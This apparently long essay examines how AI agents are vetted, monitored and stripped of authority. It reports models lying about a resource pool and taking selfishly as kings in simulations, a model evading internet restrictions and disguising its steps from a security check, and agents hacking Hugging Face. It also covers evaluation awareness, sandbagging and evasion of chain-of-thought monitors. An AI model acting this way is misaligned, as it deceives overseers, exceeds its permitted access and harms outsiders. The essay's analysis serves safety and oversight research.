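In the basic version, all four players choose at the same time. In another, three workers choose first, and then a boss sees what they took and chooses under the same $30 limit. In a third, a king also chooses last but can take everything that is left. In the final version, the king announces the size of the pool to the peasants beforehand and may lie about it. Borah ran each version five times per model. The table shows how often the pool lasted all 12 rounds for six of the eleven models.

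| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

As boss, GPT-5 took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in every round, but the limit kept the pool from ever running out. Without the limit, the pool lasted about four rounds.

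The peasants share the blame, though. GPT-5's peasants took too much in 64% of their turns, compared with 8% when they were workers under a boss. They often reasoned that restraint was pointless under a king with no limit. Because the same model played every role, the experiment doesn't show how a GPT-5 king would treat peasants who held back.

Human readers also classified samples of the models' written reasoning, and judged that GPT-5 mostly considered the group's interests when it was boss and mostly its own when it was king. GPT-5's weights were the same in both roles, so power did not alter the model, though someone who had only the transcripts might conclude that power had corrupted it. Only its situation changed, as on the revelation view. GPT-5 would have passed a test among equals five times out of five, with no hint of how it would reason as king. The examiner had to make it king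 to discover that, which is easy in a simulation but impossible with a presidential candidate.

The pool's survival does not prove that GPT-4o has good character, although it makes GPT-4o look like the model to trust. In a successful run that Borah plots, its king took little until the last round and then took a large share. A purely selfish king might do the same. If nobody takes anything, each player earns $30 a round, while a king who takes the whole $120 earns $40 once and ends the game. He should therefore wait until he has no future earnings to lose. When GPT-4o's king could lie, it misstated the size of the pool in all 40 rounds it played.

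Misunderstanding the game didn't cause the collapses either. GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a written test, yet its groups emptied the pool almost immediately under a king. Many of the Swiss leaders in the payout game also knew they should have acted differently. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, the results barely changed, so those models probably weren't acting out stories about wicked kings.

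Five runs are very few. A model that failed 45% of the time would still pass all five about one time in 20. Borah also set the models to give their most likely answer each time, which makes the five runs more alike than independent trials would be. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5 from 2025, so their results are weak evidence of how GPT-6.2 Astra would behave as king.

The comparison with people is also weak. GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 in the first round, close to the $18.16 average for human kings in 2011, but the humans played only one round and so had no reason to consider how their choice would affect later ones. Borah also reports that the human peasants left $13.41 in the pool. That figure can't be right as described, because three peasants who may each take at most $30 always leave at least $30.

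### One model in every office

SovSim varies how much power one player has. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta and Kumaraguru, 2026) kept models in government roles and varied how the government was organised. In each run, a single model played 21 to 28 institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament and a supreme court. Another program passed messages between them and decided what happened. A separate AI model then checked the transcripts for corruption in short segments.

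They used three designs, labelled communist, socialist and US federal, and stressed that none represents a real country. The first concentrates authority in an executive. The second has an elected parliament, a constitutional court and a formal role for unions and cooperatives. The third separates the executive, legislature and judiciary. The table shows the share of runs with at least one sufficiently serious failure. The share that included severe corruption, such as large-scale bribery or theft, is in brackets.

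| Model | Concentrated executive | Parliament with unions and cooperatives | Separated branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88% (50%) | 30% (10%) | 75% (17%) |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 40% (10%) | 10% (0%) | 80% (40%) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8b | 100% (60%) | 70% (30%) | 90% (50%) |
| Qwen3.5-2b | 100% (70%) | 100% (80%) | 90% (70%) |
| Qwen3.5-4b | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| Qwen3.5-9b | 100% (80%) | 100% (50%) | 100% (100%) |

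Vedanta and Kumaraguru conclude that structure matters more than the choice of model, except where a model fails nearly every time under any structure. That is a fair reading of the results for GPT-5-mini and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Changing the structure moved their failure rates by 58 and 70 percentage points, while switching between the two models under the same structure moved the rate by at most 48. But only these two models had failure rates well below 100% in more than one design, and in the second design the choice between Claude and Qwen3.5-4b matters a great deal.

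The table doesn't support very well the suggestion that sufficiently capable models can overwhelm any structure. Qwen3.5-4b, a small model, failed every time, whereas the much more capable Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the lowest failure rates in two of the three designs.

Separated branches, which Madison would have recommended, did not reliably help. With Claude, they failed in eight of ten runs, compared with four of ten for a concentrated executive, though a gap that size could easily be chance with so few runs. The design with separated branches also had the most institutions, which may have produced more text and so more chances to fail, since a single bad segment was enough to fail a run.

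The AI judge's errors add uncertainty to the results. On 200 segments that people also read, a majority of the readers agreed with 82% of the judge's corrupt labels, and the judge caught 74% of the segments that the majority called corrupt. Vedanta and Kumaraguru infer that their reported corruption rates are slightly too low. That may be true for segments but not for whole runs, because a long run gives the judge many chances to raise a false alarm.

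Separated branches may also have done poorly because the same model played both the auditor and the department under audit, whereas Madison's rival offices were held by different people. A model that tended to overlook a certain kind of abuse would overlook it in both roles. The study can't test this explanation because it never mixed models within a government. A government could cheaply test mixed models before relying on separated branches of this kind.

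Vedanta and Kumaraguru recommend testing AI systems under realistic institutional rules before giving them real authority, and keeping logs and human oversight afterwards. If they are right that an institution's structure affects how models behave, an examiner should test a model in the role it will have and alongside the other models it will work with, because passing in one institution would be weak evidence of how it would behave in another.

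### Failures that appeared only in use

An examiner also has to guess how long the job will last. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule at each step. It will break a rule at least once in about 2% of 20-step tests, but in about 86% of 2,000-step jobs.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model with failures that the company's existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI had designed the model to work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. The company saw the failures when it let some employees use the model under monitoring.

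In one case, the model got around restrictions meant to keep it off the public internet and posted its results on a public site. Its instructions allowed only an internal channel, but they conflicted with those of the public benchmark it was working on, which said to post on that site. In another case, a security check blocked the model from something it wasn't supposed to have, and it disguised its next steps so the check no longer detected them.

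Earlier models usually gave up when they hit such a barrier. They may have been just as willing to ignore a limit but less able to get past it. If so, their good results reflected a lack of opportunity, as with the mayor whom nobody had offered a bribe.

OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long jobs, so it trained this one to retain them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions, because a harmful sequence can be made up of steps that each look harmless. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether to let it continue. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor. It restored limited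 access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious evasion.

This is staged empowerment, and the early limits worked, since OpenAI found the failures while few people were using the model. The evidence that the repairs worked is weaker. OpenAI gives no figures for the replay, which couldn't reproduce the original situations exactly. Tests built from past failures are also best at catching the same failures again, and OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour.

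The tests also keep changing after a model has passed them. OpenAI (2026) notes in the GPT-6 Astra system card that it updated some of the alignment evaluations after the release and added the model's results on the new versions.

### Models that recognise a test

More testing doesn't help if the model can tell when someone is testing it. Let *a* be the share of tests that it recognises, *f*₁ its failure rate when it thinks it is in a test, and *f*₂ its failure rate when it doesn't. The examiner measures

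$$a f_1 + (1 - a) f_2$$

If a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise, the examiner will measure a failure rate of 0.5%. Running ten times as many tests would reduce the margin of error around 0.5% without bringing the estimate closer to 5%.

The examiner can't learn *f*₂ from tests that the model recognises. This evaluation awareness does no harm if *f*₁ and *f*₂ are equal, as they would be for someone who is honest whether or not anyone is watching. It may even help a little in use, because a model that mistakes real work for a test will behave well there too.

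In a system card passage that thezvi quotes, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These signs may miss some cases, since a model could recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI also found that, in some tests, the new model was better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. The long-running model's chain of thought had stated that it was trying to get around the security check, but later models may not all do the same.

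This awareness could also distort capability tests. By hiding a skill, which researchers call sandbagging, a model might escape the restrictions that a high score would bring. thezvi suspects that this happened in GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests. OpenAI found little progress, one outside group found large improvements, and another found a mix of gains and losses. Selective sandbagging would fit those results, but so would tests that measure different skills, and nobody has confirmed thezvi's suspicion.

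### Tests that hand over real power

Examiners can try to make tests so realistic that the model can't tell them from real work. Such tests can be dangerous, because to learn whether a model would misuse a power, examiners may have to give it something close to that power.

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's internal agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a cybersecurity test. The test called for hacking skills, and the agents had enough ability and access to use them on an outsider. When a police force tests an officer by leaving out a wallet of cash, it risks losing the cash, but here the company that suffered the loss had nothing to do with the test.

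Running thousands of trials makes AI vetting very informative, but it also raises the risk that a realistic test will cause real harm outside the test. If each test has a one in 10,000 chance of causing such harm, 5,000 tests have about a 39% chance of causing it at least once.

OpenAI concluded in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it shouldn't rely solely on sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments that limit what a model can reach. The company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access, monitors them, and has teams of its strongest models try to break out to find weaknesses first. A model without internet access does less damage if it misbehaves, but its surroundings also look less like the ones it will work in, so the model may more easily recognise that it is being tested.

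The incident also raises the question of when vetting should begin, since a test before public release comes too late to stop agents from breaking into another company during development. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore added an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. It now requires one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to document their safety case before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour.

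Some risk comes before any test, because a model must be partly trained before anyone can test it. On 20 September, a model in training found a gap in restrictions meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the run stopped about two and a half hours later. OpenAI said the model wasn't GPT-6.1 Astra. Somebody therefore has to monitor a model and be ready to intervene quickly even while it is still being vetted.

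### Background checks for models

Examiners can learn about a model from more than its answers. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards from the inside. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the claims that one of them, Apollo Research, will check:

- Training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions.
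- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- The model has not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors would notice reasoning that led to it.

This is a lot like a security clearance investigation, which looks at a person's upbringing, interview answers and work record. An investigator can't go back and observe an applicant's childhood, but Apollo will have access to training data and to versions of the model saved at different stages of training. Another of the four, Goodfire, will study what happens inside models as they learn. A model's internal workings are much easier to record than the brain activity that Althaus and Baumann hoped to measure, though researchers still have to work out what the recordings mean.

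ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, and that METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Outside examiners have less reason than the developer to want a model to pass, but they depend on the developer for access. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

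Apollo's team of six has four months for the work. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, so by the time Apollo publishes its findings, many people may be using a model it never examined.

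## Revocable authority for AI agents

Apollo's findings could go out of date even if OpenAI never released another model, because people keep changing the software around an agent's model after testing. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, lists new tools, memories, learned skills and instructions among the changes that can make an old permission unsuitable. A permission can also become unsuitable when the agent stays the same but its circumstances change.

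### How an agent can change after its tests

Retraining comes closest to being corrupted by power, because it alters the model's weights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that as reinforcement learning goes on, models can increasingly favour what their grader prefers over what users ask for. But the reward caused this change, so a model with no authority over anything could change in the same way. A developer also knows when it has retrained a model, and can test the model again.

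Stored memory is harder to classify as part of an agent or part of its situation. Shajari describes experimental systems in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. These systems show that an agent can change through experience even if its weights stay frozen, but not that it tends to get worse. For example, an agent might note over a year that nobody enforces a certain spending rule, and then start to ignore the rule. Its disposition has changed if the notes count as part of the agent, but only its situation has changed if the agent is just the model. Either way, its owner can restore the original agent by deleting the notes, whereas a mayor's experience can't be erased.

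New tools fit the revelation view better. Srivastava (2026) points out in *R-BED* that a model can behave acceptably on its own but exceed its authority once it has tools, permissions and information from untrusted sources. A customer-service agent that can't issue refunds can't overpay anyone, so tests without a refund tool reveal little about how it would use one. The extra option in the payout games had a similar effect on students. Some failures with tools are plain mistakes, though. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite research finding that efforts to improve models' reasoning made them more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had returned.

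An agent can also deteriorate during a single long task. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025. Claude found drinks that employees wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to anyone who pressed for them. Later it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told Claude it was a computer program, it tried to contact the company's security team.

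Confusion that builds up over a long record of work seems to explain this better than corruption does. Claude's conduct got worse with time in the job, as the corruption view predicts, but the gains went to its customers rather than to Claude. OpenAI's long-running model also had trouble keeping track of its instructions.

When Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and a second agent as chief executive, the business did much better in Anthropic's own offices. At the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. This may be a case of revelation, in which the new customers exposed that the system had been easy to persuade all along.

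None of this is evidence that authority itself makes an AI system worse. Researchers could test that by running two copies of an agent for the same length of time, giving only one of them authority over others, and then setting both the same tasks. But an agent can clearly drift, whatever the cause, and whoever granted its permissions needs a way to respond.

### Permissions with version numbers

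An ordinary software permission works like a key, which opens the door until somebody changes the lock. Shajari proposes a permission that lasts only while current evidence supports it. The principal, the person or organisation the agent acts for, sets a ceiling *A* on what it may ever do. What it may do at time *t* can be narrower:

$$A_{\text{eff}}^{(t)} \preceq A$$

An agent's current authority allows nothing that its ceiling forbids. Evidence counts towards this authority only if it is still valid and applies to present conditions. Suppose tests show that an agent trades shares safely in calm markets, and then the market crashes. The test results are still genuine, but they no longer apply. The system might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person to approve each trade, or let the agent only make recommendations. New evidence can restore the agent's authority, up to the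 ceiling.

An agent may act some time after it receives approval, so each version of its authority has a number, which Shajari calls an epoch. In the paper's example, the system approves an order under epoch 41 and puts it in a queue. Before the order reaches the market, new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit, and the epoch becomes 42. The software that controls access to the market rejects the order because its epoch is out of date. To trade after that, the agent needs a complete new approval under epoch 42. The trading policy did not change, so a system that cancelled approvals only when the rules changed would have let the order through.

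Srivastava adds to each piece of evidence a record of the exact system tested, an expiry date, and a list of what the evidence depends on. A change then cancels only the evidence that depended on what changed. If a shop replaces its agent's payment tool, it has to retest the refund limit but perhaps not the agent's grasp of French. Without a rule like this, a shop that updates its agent often would have to either retest everything each time or trust old results.

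The evidence that these designs work is thin. Shajari tested the version numbers and the shrinking and recovery of authority in one simulated trading domain with a simulated broker. The tests show that the software followed its rules in those scenarios, and Shajari doesn't claim that the software would prevent harm elsewhere. Srivastava's proposal has had no empirical test.

The guarantee against outdated orders can also fail if the software takes a second to send an order after checking the number, because the agent could lose its authority during that second. And since authority shrinks only when bad news arrives, an agent that hid its losses would keep its limits until someone discovered the losses.

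Shajari explains why agents need such controls more than employees do. A company can give a trusted employee wide powers because professional duty, supervision, career prospects and the law also restrain her. An agent has no career to protect, so sanctions, which seem to have restrained many Brazilian mayors, do little unless a developer builds them into its training. Limits, monitoring and removal still work because they don't depend on the agent caring what happens to it.

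### The law in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, combines vetting with constraint. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, must show that a system meets the Act's requirements before they sell it. Afterwards they must keep collecting data on how it performs, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. The people overseeing the system must be able to notice anomalies and to override or reverse what it does.

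Under the EU AI Act, a system that changes after its assessment may count as substantially modified, and the provider must then assess it again. Changes the provider planned for don't count. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the Act's requirements. A provider that can't trace how its agent is changing can hardly show that it planned for those changes. The paper also recommends enforcing an agent's limits outside the model, where the model's output can't loosen them.

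Gardhouse and colleagues argue that lawmakers wrote the EU AI Act for products whose risks stay fairly stable after release and whose makers and users have clear roles. With an agent, one company may train the model, another build the agent and a third use it, and none of them might see the whole problem. Many agents also fall outside the Act's high-risk category. For those inside it, the EU has postponed the duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

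The Act's strongest power of revocation has applied since August 2026, when the European Commission became able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which most agents run on. The Commission can demand information, evaluate a model, require its provider to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines. But withdrawing a model from the market would affect every company that uses it, so it is a clumsy response to one badly behaved agent. National authorities supervise many of the agents themselves, and Gardhouse and colleagues worry that this split could delay action. They also doubt that regulators have the necessary expertise, or that occasional checks are enough for systems that act continuously.

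### Outsiders inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A developer won't publish some of what it knows about its models because criminals or competitors could use it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between the evaluators' understanding and the company's.

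Anthropic began with METR in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data and the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, is on the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

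METR has criticised Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed one of the company's risk reports and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought the survey's sample, questions and framing were too weak to show much about risk.

OpenAI announced narrower arrangements in November with the four organisations already described. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, said only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones'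 *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that OpenAI acknowledged giving METR a smaller task than METR had proposed. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and OpenAI's employees may hesitate to do so. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If they are, the dismissals could make the evaluations less informative whether or not OpenAI's account is correct.

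Evaluators' financial ties to the companies they evaluate are another weak point. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators has published an open letter against such ties. An evaluator with other business at stake has more to lose from a harsh finding. But METR and similar nonprofits are small, and evaluations still need funding.

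The rights the companies have announced cover what evaluators may see and publish. The company apparently still decides whether to pause a model or narrow its permissions, so embedded evaluators provide monitoring, and removal depends on who reads their reports.

### Withdrawing permission in time

Cancelling an agent's permission doesn't bring back money it has sent or files it has published. The most that can be lost before the cancellation takes effect is

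$$r \times m \times \tau$$

where *r* is how many actions the agent can take per hour, *m* is the most that one action can lose, and *τ* is how many hours it takes to notice and respond. An agent that can issue 1,200 refunds an hour, each up to $50, could lose $60,000 in an hour. A cap of $2,000 on total refunds per hour would cut this to $2,000 even if nobody responded any faster. Srivastava similarly wants limits on the size, rate, scope and duration of a failure. They don't help with an action that can do enormous harm on its own, which needs approval beforehand or should stay out of the agent's reach.

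OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of *τ*. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring detects something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That makes about an hour, during which an agent acting once a second could act 3,600 times.

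OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the attack on Hugging Face through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The alert came more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so an hour would have been enough time to stop the attack. But OpenAI already knew what had happened when it ran this test, and a new kind of attack might be harder to detect. In the September incident, when a model in training reached the internet, a person began to examine the alert three minutes after it arrived, and the run still continued for more than two hours.

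### Overseers who stop looking

Many agents ask a person for permission before an important step. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this makes people worse at supervising them. Users who keep clicking "approve" stop reading what they approve. They tend to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, and programmers who supervise coding agents treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do. The less of the work people do themselves, the less able they are to recognise a mistake or take over, a problem the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on studies of other automated systems and early reports from users of agents, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

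If they are right, the overseer drifts as well as the agent. She gets worse at the job the longer she holds it, because she has too little to do rather than because she has power. Her careless approvals may also become training data and teach later models that people don't mind the actions she approved.

Suppose an agent makes 500 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. An overseer who spends 30 seconds on each request reads for more than four hours a day and finds a harmful one about once every two days. If software could pick out the 20 riskiest requests, she could spend five minutes on each and finish in under two hours, but she would then depend on the software to pick the right ones.

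Mitchell and colleagues recommend adding pauses that make people think before they approve, rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue, and having them keep practising the underlying work. A company could also slip harmful requests into the queue to see who approves them, as some police forces do with planted wallets.

Professional investigators also face large amounts of material. METR and a partner organisation had six days on site to examine the Hugging Face attack. Mother Jones reports that they admitted having to leave much of the analysis to AI agents with much worse judgement than human researchers.

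### What it costs to watch and to stop

OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, though this varies a lot between tasks. To limit this use, simple detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which use more computing power.

Whether monitoring is worth 20% of an agent's computing cost depends on what the agent could do. Under the rule used for human officials, if 2.4% of agents are bad and monitoring prevents 70% of the harm they do, it is worth its cost when a bad agent would cause losses of more than about twelve times the cost of its computing. An agent that controls payments or power stations could easily cause losses that large, while one that sorts photographs probably couldn't. OpenAI's estimate comes largely from its own research, so the cost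 for ordinary commercial agents may be different.

Stopping an agent can cost much more than watching it. If a problem would cause a loss *L*, its owner thinks there is a chance *p* that the agent has that problem, and doing without the agent costs *W*, withdrawing it is worthwhile when

$$pL > W$$

Let *L* be $1 million. When a company first tries an agent, staff can easily take back the work, so *W* might be $10,000, and the company will stop the agent if it sees even a 1% chance that something is wrong. Five years later those staff have left, and *W* might be $400,000. The company then keeps the agent running unless it puts that chance at 40% or more, even though it has the same formal right to revoke the agent's permission. Fearon's voters had the same trouble carrying out their threat to remove the mayor when the challenger was worse.

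OpenAI did withdraw authority from its AI models in the summer of 2026. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then decided task by task what could resume. It also spent two weeks with reinforcement learning paused on its newest models intended for release, and later moved Astra into more secure environments. The company says these measures caused great cost and delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the week after their move, while computing power for other models rose by 17.2%. Having other work for the hardware must have made OpenAI's decision easier, whereas a hospital that runs its appointments through a single agent has nothing to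 switch to.

Withdrawing only part of the agent's authority lowers *W*. If the hospital can make its agent ask for approval instead of switching it off, it can act on a weaker suspicion. Staff can also practise running appointments without the agent one day a month. This loses some efficiency, but it helps the hospital stay able to stop using the agent.

### Who holds the power to revoke

The power to revoke an agent's authority is also a power over people. A developer that can cut off a hospital's agent at any moment dominates the hospital in Pettit's sense, even if it never uses that power. A developer can also abuse the power by leaving a profitable agent running after the developer's own monitors have raised the alarm. Requiring someone to supervise the developer would restart the regress of guardians, because that supervisor would need supervision too.

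Madison's answer was to divide the power, and the same can be done here. The company using an agent, its developer and a regulator could each have the power to narrow its permissions, and at least two of the three would have to agree to widen them again. No single party could then keep a dangerous agent running. This would also cause more false alarms. If each of the three needlessly stops the agent on 1% of days, independently of the others, it will be idle on about 3% of days. A rival or a hostile official could also stop it on purpose, so anyone who narrows its permissions should have to give reasons that a court can examine.

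Outside the EU, most of this remains voluntary. In September, the large American developers signed an accord at the White House that commits them to using independent auditors or evaluators, but they choose their own. Courts may provide a more adversarial check. California sued OpenAI in November, and ITPro reports that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control.

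Perfect revocability also creates a danger. Popper argued that even a tyrant has to make concessions to his police and hangmen. AI agents that accept every limit and order from whoever controls their permissions would need no concessions. If they did the work of the police, they would free the tyrant from one of the few constraints he can't abolish by decree.
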